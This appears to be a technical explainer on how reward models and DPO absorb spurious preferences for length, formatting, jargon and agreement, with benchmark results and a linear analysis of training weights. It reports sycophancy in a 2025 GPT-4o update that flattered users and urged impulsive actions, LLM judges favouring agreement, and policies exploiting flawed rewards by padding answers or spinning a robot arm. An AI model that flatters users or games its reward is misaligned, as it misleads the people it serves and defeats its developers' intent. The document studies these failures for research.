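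The DeBERTa model usually picked the correct answer when that answer was long, but did no better than chance when it was short. Several of the newer models were instead more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was long. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) attributes this to developers' efforts to remove length bias from their training data. That is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it because the old and new models differ in many other ways.

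On general instructions, the five models' correlations between reward and length for answers to the same prompt averaged 0.10 in magnitude. The 2023 reward models had correlations between 0.55 and 0.72. The two studies used different prompts and responses, so only the broad decline is reliable.

A reward model that depends less on length may still depend just as much on style. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on pairs in which stylistic cues conflict with the human preference. The models matched the human preference on 20.3% to 50.7% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. One model, which scored 22.9%, belongs to the same Skywork family as three of the newer models that Fein and colleagues tested.

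Language models acting as judges also continue to favour longer answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied medical answers and found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the judges' rankings on one set of questions, and 3 places in six-turn conversations. The comparison holds the question and judge fixed and controls for which model wrote the answer, but the longer answers may have been more thorough. The results in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) are more concerning, because the preferred clinical answers were systematically longer while preference was negatively associated with qualities critical to safety.

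Raw length is a poor measure of a policy's length bias because some questions need long answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) proposes measuring how much longer a response is than the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient, using only prompts for which a short answer is enough.

### When a longer answer is better

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that treating length as pure bias makes reward models worse, because some prompts call for longer answers. They split WebGPT pairs into "length-neutral" and "length-sensitive" groups and report how often each reward model picked the wrong response.

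| Reward model | Errors, length-neutral pairs | Errors, length-sensitive pairs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.2% | 19.5% | 62.2% |
| Trained on length-balanced data | 37.2% | 44.3% | 59.1% |
| Length weighted according to the prompt | 46.6% | 30.5% | 63.2% |

Bu and colleagues called a pair length-neutral if the chosen response was shorter and length-sensitive otherwise, regardless of whether the prompt needed a long answer. A reward model that stops favouring length will almost inevitably make more errors on the length-sensitive pairs and fewer on the length-neutral ones. Random guessing would produce 50% errors on both. The rise from 19.5% to 44.3% therefore does not by itself show that removing length harms judgement on prompts that need long answers.

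The fall in overall accuracy, from 62.2% to 59.1%, is better evidence that length helps predict the label. On Stack the fall was larger, from 60.7% to 54.2%. Letting the prompt determine the weight on length raised accuracy slightly in the main experiment, but with two other base models accuracy was slightly below the ordinary reward model's. The evidence for adjusting the weight to each prompt is therefore weaker than the evidence that length helps predict the label.

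Accuracy on human labels can't show whether that information concerns quality or only the judges' taste for long answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed the PRISM ratings and found stable differences in how much weight people gave to length. Participants who had asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave length less weight.

Evidence that does not depend on preference labels suggests that shortening responses can remove useful content. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) told models that the user liked short answers and checked which information they still included. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's median answer fell from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical items it included fell from 88% to 70%. GPT-6 Luna's median answer fell from 162 words to 108, and its share of critical items fell only from 97% to 94%. Both models dropped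 a larger proportion of optional items than of critical ones, so much of what they cut was expendable.

A longer response also does not necessarily explain more. In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), students showed less understanding after longer replies from an AI tutor, but more after replies with concrete elaboration, even when the analysis accounted for length. The researchers did not vary length experimentally, so students who were already struggling may have received longer replies.

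## How can the effect of tone, formatting or agreement be measured separately?

Much of the evidence on length comes from responses as models happened to write them, and in those the longer answer may also be more thorough or better formatted. Tone and agreement have the same problem and are harder to count. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, use sentiment as their example. To find out whether a reward model favours positive text, an auditor might subtract its average score for negative responses from its average score for positive ones:

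$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}} = \text{mean}\big(R \mid W=1\big) - \text{mean}\big(R \mid W=0\big),$$

where $R$ is the score and $W$ is 1 if a response has the attribute. If the negative responses also contain more typos, the difference includes the effect of typos, and a reward model that ignored sentiment completely could seem to favour it. A regression can separate the two effects only if the auditor thought to measure typos.

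The auditor really wants to know how much the score would change if the same response had the opposite sentiment and nothing else were different. In the notation of causal inference, this is the average treatment effect,

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big],$$

where $X$ is the prompt and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are two versions of one response, with and without the attribute. A dataset normally contains only one of them, so someone has to write the other.

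### Rewriting a response twice

A language model can rewrite a response to vary one attribute, so that the two versions can be compared. But when Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change a response's sentiment or length "but change *nothing* else", it made other changes too, and almost always corrected typos. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore measures the effect of these other changes as well as that of the attribute.

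RATE gets around this by rewriting twice:

1. Label each response as having the attribute or not.
2. Have a language model rewrite it to the opposite.
3. Have the model rewrite the result back again.
4. Score the two rewrites and subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.
5. Average these differences over the dataset.

RATE never uses the original's score. To check the method, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that should make no difference, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points,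 while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives zero. Across the dataset, the estimates from single rewrites and from plain averages moved further from zero as Reber and colleagues added typos, but RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

The cancellation takes two lines of algebra. Suppose the score is $g(W) + h(s)$, where $s$ stands for surface marks such as typos and formatting. The original has marks $s_0$, and the rewriter replaces them with marks of its own that are worth $\bar h$ on average. For an original that has the attribute, the expected differences are

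$$\text{one rewrite:}\quad [g(1) + h(s_0)] - [g(0) + \bar h] = g(1) - g(0) + [h(s_0) - \bar h],$$

$$\text{two rewrites:}\quad [g(1) + \bar h] - [g(0) + \bar h] = g(1) - g(0).$$

This assumes that the rewriter leaves the same marks, on average, whether it adds or removes the attribute, and that a mark changes the reward model's score by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present.

Two sample rewrites show how much depends on the first assumption. In one, GPT-4o had to make a reply more positive, and it replaced a request for clarification with an answer. The score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. The second rewrite made the tone less positive but kept the answer, and scored 0.094, so RATE estimates the effect of sentiment as 0.014 instead of 0.031. In the other sample, GPT-4o made a reply negative by changing what a degree is "able to" provide into what it is "unable to" provide. The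 score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the second rewrite restored the meaning. Because both rewrites changed the content along with the tone, RATE counts the full effect of the content change as an effect of sentiment.

RATE gave much smaller effects than plain averages did for length, complexity and helpfulness in leading reward models of 2024, and larger ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing plain averages. That is a reason to read the correlations from 2023 with care, but it doesn't contradict the finding that policies earn reward by writing more, because the rewriter was told to add only words, whereas a policy that writes longer answers can also add content.

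### Where models and people disagree

An effect on the score is not necessarily a mistake, because people may like the attribute too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to compare models with human judges on five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrite it again to tone the feature down. The sycophancy questions all express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques.

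Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The judges were paid online workers, except for vagueness, where the researchers judged the pairs themselves because the questions were technical. Bharadwaj and colleagues then calculated two rates for each feature $p$:

$$\text{Skew}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{Miscalibration}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|.$$

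Here $m_i$ is 1 if the model prefers the exaggerated version in pair $i$, and $h_i$ is 1 if most people do. Skew is how often the model picks the exaggerated version, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. Miscalibration can be high even when the model and the human majority have the same skew. For example, if each picks the exaggerated version in half the pairs but never in the same pair, miscalibration is 100%.

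The four reward models tested had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the Skywork preference data. On average, they disagreed with people in 39.4% of cases, and the disagreement rate exceeded 50% for both jargon and vagueness. The models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. They preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. Across the five features, having more of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and at −0.12 with people's.

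Structure was the exception, with miscalibration of only about 15%. The reward models picked the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people picked it about as often. Two judges who each picked it 89.5% of the time at random would disagree on about 19% of pairs. The low figure therefore shows that models and people both tend to prefer lists, but it is weak evidence that they agree on when a list is appropriate.

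Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time, although people mostly rejected jargon when it was tested in isolation. One explanation is that jargon in ordinary responses tends to accompany expertise, which people want. A confounded difference like this would produce the observed pattern, but the comparison can't confirm it because the questions and judges also differed.

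These results have some weaknesses. With 100 pairs per feature, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The human judges often disagreed among themselves, so even an ideal model would not reach zero miscalibration. Some rewrites also changed more than one feature. In the published vagueness example, the vague answer is a series of short labelled items and the specific one is continuous prose, so part of the models' apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for lists. A second rewrite can't cancel a change that appears in only one direction. For structure, the appendix gives the wrong instruction for the second rewrite, which is to remove agreeable language. This is probably a copying error, but it makes that test harder to check.

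Skew also measures how often a reward model prefers responses with a given feature, but not by how much. If two responses are identical except for a list, a model with any positive weight on lists will always score the one with the list higher. A skew of 90% therefore shows a consistent direction, but measuring the strength of the effect requires a score difference like RATE's.

### Formatting on its own

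Formatting is easier to isolate than tone because researchers can remove it without changing the words. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collected responses that contained a given pattern, removed the pattern, and had preference models choose between the two versions. It used 200 pairs per pattern and counted a tie as half a win. The table shows how often some of the models preferred the version with the pattern. A model with no preference for the pattern would score 50%.

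| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| FsfairX, a reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias, FsfairX retrained to reduce bias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |
| ArmoRM, a reward model with several separate scores | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| Zephyr, a DPO model scored by its implicit reward | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 58.0% |

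The developers of OffsetBias had retrained FsfairX against several known biases, but formatting was not among them, and its preference for lists became stronger.

FsfairX's preferences match small imbalances in its training data. Bold text appears in 2.4% of the preferred responses and 1.7% of the rejected ones, and the model favours it. Emojis appear in 0.5% of the preferred responses and 0.6% of the rejected ones, and the model disfavours them. For all six patterns that Zhang and colleagues tested, the model favours whichever version is more common among preferred responses. This is unlikely to be chance, but it is still a correlation, so they also ran an experiment.

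Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted every example that contained the pattern under study. A reward model trained on the rest showed almost no preference for lists, choosing them 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the chosen response had a list and the rejected one was the same response without it. Adding 0.14%, or about 100 pairs, raised the preference for lists to 71.5%, and adding 0.7%, or about 500 pairs, raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%. When they used the biased reward models to label data for DPO, the resulting policies used more bold text and lists, although the starting model already used both often.

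So few pairs were enough partly because no other pairs in the data contained the pattern. The added pairs also differed in nothing else, so the reward model could fit their labels only by learning the pattern. Ordinary data would contain some good answers without lists and some bad answers with them, so the same number of pairs would probably have a smaller effect.

### Crossing correctness with style

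*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses about 1,300 prompts to test whether a preference for style is strong enough to make a model choose a wrong answer, which none of these tests shows. For a prompt about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to an answer that correctly said the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same answer with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

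Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response (for safety prompts, an appropriate and an inappropriate one), and each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons:

| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with Markdown |
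|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct answer detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct answer detailed, with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for correctness and 0.7 for each step up in style. It gets every easy and normal pair right. In a hard pair, the correct answer still leads by 0.3 if the wrong answer is one step more elaborate, but trails by 0.4 if the wrong answer is two steps more elaborate. The model's accuracy on hard pairs is therefore 67%. Normal accuracy measures how well a model recognises the better answer when style is equal, and the gap between easy and hard accuracy shows how much style affects its choices.

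The reward model with the best average score in 2024, an early Skywork model, scored 89.0% on easy pairs and 46.6% on hard ones, worse than guessing. Newer models score much higher. The scores in the next table come from Liu and colleagues, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) and *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues used a sample of 500 prompts, so small differences between their scores and the others mean little.

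| Model | Source | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Liu and colleagues | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Li and colleagues | 91.9% | 87.3% | 70.6% | 21.3 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* | 91.7% | 87.3% | 76.1% | 15.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 4.1 |
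| GPT-6 Astra, as a judge | Li and colleagues | 90.3% | 91.8% | 90.1% | 0.2 |

GPT-6 Astra's tiny gap between easy and hard pairs is an average over different kinds of prompt. On open-ended chat, its accuracy fell from 84.9% on easy pairs to 77.4% on hard ones. It did slightly better on the hard pairs for mathematics, code and requests it should refuse, so the drop on chat barely shows in the average.

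Training data alone doesn't determine how well a reward model resists the influence of style. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports two models of the same size, trained on the same 26 million pairs but built on different language models. The one built on Llama scored 86.5% on hard pairs, and the one built on Qwen scored 70.1%.

RM-Bench can separate the effect of Markdown from that of length, because two of its styles are both detailed and differ mainly in formatting. Its detailed answers contain more information as well as more words than its concise ones, so it can't separate the effects of length and detail. In chat, the correct answers average 40 tokens in the concise style and 351 in the detailed one. Li and colleagues caution that the restyling may have changed some of the content, and that the benchmark's overlap with models' training data is unknown.

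A reward model should ignore style only when the user has no preference about it. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow different users' preferences among responses written in controlled styles. The best of the 24 models tested picked the right response in about 70% of pairs.

### Agreement with the user

Agreement is harder to judge than formatting because it is sometimes correct. For example, a response should agree with a user who says that 91 is not prime, but not with one who says it is.

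Early evidence came from regression. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used a language model to describe responses in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF using a list of interpretable features. They then estimated how well each feature predicted the human choice with the others held fixed. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. The annotators also favoured truthful responses. The estimates control only for the listed features and don't distinguish agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong.

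*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) separates appropriate agreement from flattery by using a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. In Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. This weakens the case that human labels teach flattery in general, but they may still do so on particular topics or with particular users.

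The rewritten pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* suggest that human labels may not be the main source of the problem. People chose the more agreeable version about half the time, and reward models chose it slightly less often. The three language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75–85% of the time. If newer judges behave similarly, preference data labelled by models could favour agreement more than data labelled by people.

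User feedback can have the same effect outside a laboratory. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update's changes weakened the influence of the company's primary reward signal.

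A thumbs-up rates a single response rather than a pair, but it is ambiguous in the same way, because the user may have liked the advice or liked being agreed with. OpenAI's account is a retrospective diagnosis, not a controlled comparison, so it can't show how much of the change came from the ratings. The account is consistent with what happened before the launch. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the behaviour and some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but the update did well with users in A/B tests, and the company released it. If training on users' immediate reactions had led the model to flatter them, a test based on those reactions was unlikely to catch the problem.

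## Why does training absorb differences that nobody meant to reward?

Length, lists, jargon and agreement each correlate with the label in some preference data. The model learns them because the first training update rewards every feature that is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, whatever the reason. Whether later updates remove that reward depends on how the judges chose, how well the model can recognise quality, and how long training runs.

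### The first update and the final weights

Moya and colleagues worked this out for the simplified form of DPO in which training is logistic regression on feature differences. Let $\theta$ be the change in the model's weights since training began. The model's lead for the chosen response is then $\beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta\phi$, and each pair contributes

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta\phi)\big)\,\Delta\phi$$

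to the gradient of the loss. The factor $1-\sigma(\cdot)$ is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong choice, so a pair it already gets right with confidence has little influence.

Before the first update, $\theta$ is zero and this factor is 1/2 for every pair. The average gradient is therefore

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi],$$

where $\mu$ is the mean feature difference between chosen and rejected responses. Gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient, so the first update raises each weight in proportion to $\mu$. If chosen responses are both better and longer on average, it rewards both quality and length.

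*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, a 2026 paper on recommender systems, argues from the direction of this gradient that DPO amplifies spurious features. To reach that conclusion it assumes that the gradient stays constant throughout training. In fact the gradient changes as soon as the weights do. For small leads, $\sigma(z)$ is close to $\frac12 + \frac z4$ (the error is below 0.02 for leads up to 1), and the average gradient becomes

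$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\theta, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top].$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each feature differs within pairs and how far the differences go together. It doesn't depend on the labels, because swapping the chosen and rejected responses flips the sign of every difference and leaves their products unchanged. The labels enter only through $\mu$. Training settles where the gradient is zero:

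$$\Sigma\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu.$$

Halving $\beta$ doubles every weight, so in this model $\beta$ doesn't affect how much length counts relative to quality. The same equations describe a linear reward model if $\beta = 1$ and the weights start at zero.

### Mean bias and leakage

With only two features, quality and length, each scaled to have variance 1, the equation has a short solution. If the two differences have correlation $\rho$, the weight on length is

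$$\theta_{\text{length}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_{\text{length}} - \rho\,\mu_{\text{quality}}}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The two terms in the numerator are the channels that Moya and colleagues identify. *Mean bias* is the term $\mu_{\text{length}}$, which is positive when chosen responses are longer on average. *Leakage* is the term $-\rho\,\mu_{\text{quality}}$, which arises because length and quality are correlated.

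The leakage term is negative when the correlation is positive, even though the word "leakage" suggests that some of the reward for quality spills over into a reward for length. Suppose that better answers tend to be longer ($\rho = 0.6$), and that chosen responses are better than rejected ones by 0.5 on average but have the same average length. With $\beta = 1$, the weight on length is −0.94. Judges can only have produced such data by marking length down, and the model learns to do the same.

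### Quality and length in numbers

The same set-up, with $\beta = 1$, unit variances and a correlation of 0.6, shows when length ends up with a reward.

Suppose the judges follow quality alone, and chosen responses are better by 0.5 on average. Longer answers tend to be better, so chosen responses are also longer, by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The first update therefore rewards length 60% as much as quality. In the final weights, however, mean bias adds 0.94 to the weight on length and leakage subtracts 0.94, so length gets a weight of 0, while quality gets a weight of 1.

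If the judges also slightly favor length, so that chosen responses are longer by 0.4, the two terms no longer cancel. Training gives quality a weight of 0.81 and length a weight of 0.31. These weights are correct, since they are the ones the judges used.

Now suppose the judges follow quality alone, but the model can't read quality accurately. It sees the true difference plus random noise of variance 1, so half the variation in its reading is error. Chosen responses still lead by 0.5 and 0.3 on average, but the variance of the quality reading is now 2, and the equations become

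$$2\,\theta_{\text{quality}} + 0.6\,\theta_{\text{length}} = 1, \qquad 0.6\,\theta_{\text{quality}} + \theta_{\text{length}} = 0.6.$$

The solution gives quality a weight of 0.39 and length a weight of 0.37. The model relies on length almost as much as on quality, although no judge cared about length. Length carries information about the part of quality missing from the model's inputs, so any good predictor would use it.

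Even when judges are accurate and quality is clearly observable, length can keep some weight if something limits the size of the weights. Developers often add a penalty on the squares of the weights, which is smaller when the reward is spread over two correlated features than when it is all put on one. A penalty of $\frac18|\theta|^2$ leaves quality with a weight of 0.45 and length with 0.16.

Stopping early has a similar effect. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on length peaks at 0.24 after 46 updates, when the weight on quality is 0.61, and falls to 0.07 by 200 updates. In most pairs quality and length point the same way, so the model quickly learns to reward the two together. It takes longer to learn to separate them, because it can only do so from the minority of pairs in which they conflict.

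| Judges | Training | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow quality alone | Runs to the end | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Also lean towards length | Runs to the end | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Follow quality alone | Model reads quality with noise | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Follow quality alone | Penalty on large weights | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Follow quality alone | Stops after 46 updates | 0.61 | 0.24 |

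### Are accurate labels enough?

According to the main theorem in Moya and colleagues' paper, if there is any mean bias, or any correlation between core and spurious features, the final weight on spurious features is "generically" not zero. This seems to conflict with the top row of that table, where the example has both but the final weight on length is exactly zero.

A footnote in the paper's appendix defines "generically" as outside a set of problems of measure zero, so an exception would require an exact numerical coincidence. That would be reasonable if $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ could take any values independently, but they are related when judges follow the core features alone. If judges choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with weights $w$, the small-lead approximation gives $\mu = \frac{\beta}{2}\Sigma w$. Substituting this into the equation for the final weights gives $\theta = w$,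 so training recovers whatever weights the judges used, including a weight of zero on length if they ignored it.

The cancellation doesn't depend on the approximation. When the model's weights equal the judges' weights, its predicted probability for every pair matches the rate at which judges make that choice, so on average training no longer changes the weight on any feature. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves the corresponding result for finite data: if the true reward is a weighted sum of features, the standard estimate converges to it. The paper also shows that a policy trained on this estimate can still fail, and that a deliberately pessimistic estimate does better when the data cover the relevant responses.

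Moya and colleagues assume that changing a spurious feature leaves human preferences unchanged, which is the very condition that makes the terms cancel. Their simulations avoid the cancellation in several ways:

- **Labels that depend on spurious features.** In the main description of the linear experiments, the simulated judge uses the full feature difference, spurious part included. This corresponds to judges who lean towards length.
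- **Training that has not finished.** One run does use a judge who follows core features alone. The spurious weights rise, then drift down, and after 15,000 steps are still above the predicted value. The paper attributes this to leads that have grown too large for the approximation. A rise and fall is also what the example predicts on the way to zero.
- **Features that never vary separately.** In a reward-model experiment, the spurious feature differs between two responses only when one particular core feature differs by the same amount. No label could separate them, and the theorem itself excludes this situation.

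Another simulation is harder to explain. In its listed settings, labels depend only on the core features, yet accuracy falls to just below chance when the spurious correlation reverses. In a simple version of that set-up, accuracy would stay above chance even with early stopping or a tight limit on the weights. The spurious features may have been linked directly to the labels, but the listed settings don't include such a link.

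*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the authors' forum post, therefore overstates the case when it says that DPO makes models care about every feature that correlates with true value, even with no misspecified preference data. A spurious feature keeps its weight if judges favour it, if the model measures quality poorly, if regularisation or incomplete training restricts the weights, or if the feature never varies independently. A model that isn't a simple weighted sum can add further errors.

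In practice, at least one of these conditions nearly always holds. Reward models have to infer correctness from text, and several tested on RM-Bench misjudged it even when style was equal. The theorem's practical warning still applies, but the right remedy depends on which condition holds. Better judges would help with biased labels but would do little for a reward model that can't distinguish a correct proof from a wrong one.

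### Why more data of the same kind doesn't help

A weight on length does no harm while length and quality go together as they did in training. The trouble starts when the model meets responses for which the relationship has changed. If the quality differences stay the same, the average lead of the better response changes by

$$\beta\,\theta_{\text{length}}\,\big(\mu'_{\text{length}} - \mu_{\text{length}}\big),$$

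where $\mu'_{\text{length}}$ is the new average difference in length. For the judges who lean towards length, the average lead is 0.53 in training and 0.28 if the length difference reverses. For the model that reads quality with noise, it falls from 0.30 to 0.09.

Moya and colleagues split the total loss of performance into two terms. The *estimation term* arises because a finite dataset gives an imprecise estimate of the final weights. It shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs, so 100 times as much data cuts it to about a tenth. The *shift term* is the gap between the best weights for the training data and the best weights for the new situation. It depends only on the two kinds of data, so adding training pairs doesn't reduce it. If the final weight on length is 0.37, more data of the same kind only brings the model's weight closer to 0.37.

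In one test, a neural network had to learn for itself which parts of its input mattered. When the spurious correlation reversed, the network picked the better item only about 25% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure stayed about the same from 2,000 training pairs to 128,000. In another comparison, the network was about 70 percentage points more accurate on pairs where the spurious features favoured the better item than on pairs where they favoured the worse one.

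The experiment's settings explain why the effect is so strong. The core features contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the variation in quality. One spurious feature tracks quality with noise of only 0.15 and has a larger scale, so anyone trying to predict the labels would rely on it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding more pairs can't help a model detect quality when the noise is in the input, but it doesn't test a model that can already detect quality clearly.

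A real language model's representation of a response can change, and more or better training may teach it to recognise correctness that it previously missed. In the example, that would reduce the noise in the quality reading and move weight from length back to quality. The argument applies only to adding more pairs like the existing ones, because adding pairs in which length and quality conflict would also change $\Sigma$ and $\mu$.

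### Features that are learned sooner

Neural networks trained by gradient descent also tend to fit simple or prominent patterns first. Researchers often attribute shortcuts to this tendency, called *simplicity bias*. It can lead to *gradient starvation*, in which little gradient remains for learning a harder feature once an easy one accounts for most examples.

Starvation happens in DPO because a pair's influence on the gradient is proportional to the probability the model still gives to the wrong choice. That probability is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 once the chosen response's lead in implicit reward reaches 2, and 0.02 once it reaches 4. If a model has reached a lead of 4 on most pairs by counting words, it learns almost nothing more from those pairs, including how to tell whether the answer is right.

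Mean bias and leakage determine the solution that training would eventually reach, while simplicity bias and starvation affect the path it takes. In a linear model with accurate labels and inputs that measure quality accurately, starvation only delays the correct solution. The delay matters because developers stop training after a limited number of passes through the data. In a deep network, starvation may also affect which features the network learns to represent. If it does, the model will measure quality poorly no matter how long training continues.

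Learning simple patterns first isn't always harmful. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a training method that learns different features at more even rates. Both were used to classify images of handwritten digits with an added pixel that also predicted the label. Ordinary gradient descent relied on the pixel less when it was faint and the digit was the more prominent feature, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright. These were image classifiers rather than reward models, but the result is a reason not to expect a change of training method to remove spurious features in general.

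### DPO compared with other training methods

When preference pairs all come from the same two models, a policy can easily learn to tell which model wrote each response. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared DPO on such pairs with DPO on pairs from a pool of models and a separate judge. The share of training pairs that the policy ranked correctly differed by about 27% between the two. The paper attributes this gap to systematic signals beyond the intended preference. A style difference between the two models would be one such signal, but the gap could also arise if quality was easier to distinguish in one set of pairs.

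In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested whether DPO is more vulnerable to spurious correlations than supervised fine-tuning or KTO. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the chosen responses and ignores the rejected ones, while KTO learns from responses marked individually as good or bad. The researchers planted spurious patterns in 10% or 90% of the training examples. In one mathematics dataset, correct solutions had to contain the words "the", "number" or "in". They trained 162 models, covering every combination of three Llama model sizes, nine datasets, three training methods and two contamination rates.

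On questions about a document, supervised fine-tuning was usually about 40–48% accurate, compared with 30–34% for DPO and KTO. On arithmetic problems, DPO and KTO did better at both contamination rates, 10% and 90%. The higher rate often changed accuracy very little, and sometimes raised it slightly in arithmetic. Accuracy on document questions fell most when the chosen response was always "no answer", which directly teaches the model not to answer.

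These comparisons are weaker evidence about spurious features than they seem. A method can score higher because it teaches arithmetic better, whether or not it resists the planted pattern, and there was no uncontaminated dataset to help separate the two effects. Many of the patterns also didn't harm accuracy. A model that has learned to put "the" in every solution can still get the sum right, so measuring accuracy won't reveal the habit. A better test would set the pattern against correctness, as RM-Bench does with style.

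### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

A reward model can rank unseen pairs almost perfectly and still reward the wrong thing. Tien, He and colleagues showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch. They generated labels from a known true reward, trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons of recorded behaviour, then trained a policy on the learned reward.

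| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the successful one, so the failures came from an incorrect reward rather than poor optimisation.

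The reaching arm folded up and spun because the reward model gave joint speed a small positive weight. Joint speed had a slight positive correlation with reward in the training recordings. The weight made little difference at the speeds in those recordings, but the policy could spin the arm far faster, and at those speeds the weight added more to the predicted reward than reaching the target did. A policy that pads its answers exploits a small weight on length in the same way.

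In nearly all the recordings for the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to reward a smaller *signed* distance between spoon and mouth. That distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, and the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. Removing irrelevant inputs helped the reaching task a great deal but couldn't fix this error, because the spoon's position was relevant to feeding.

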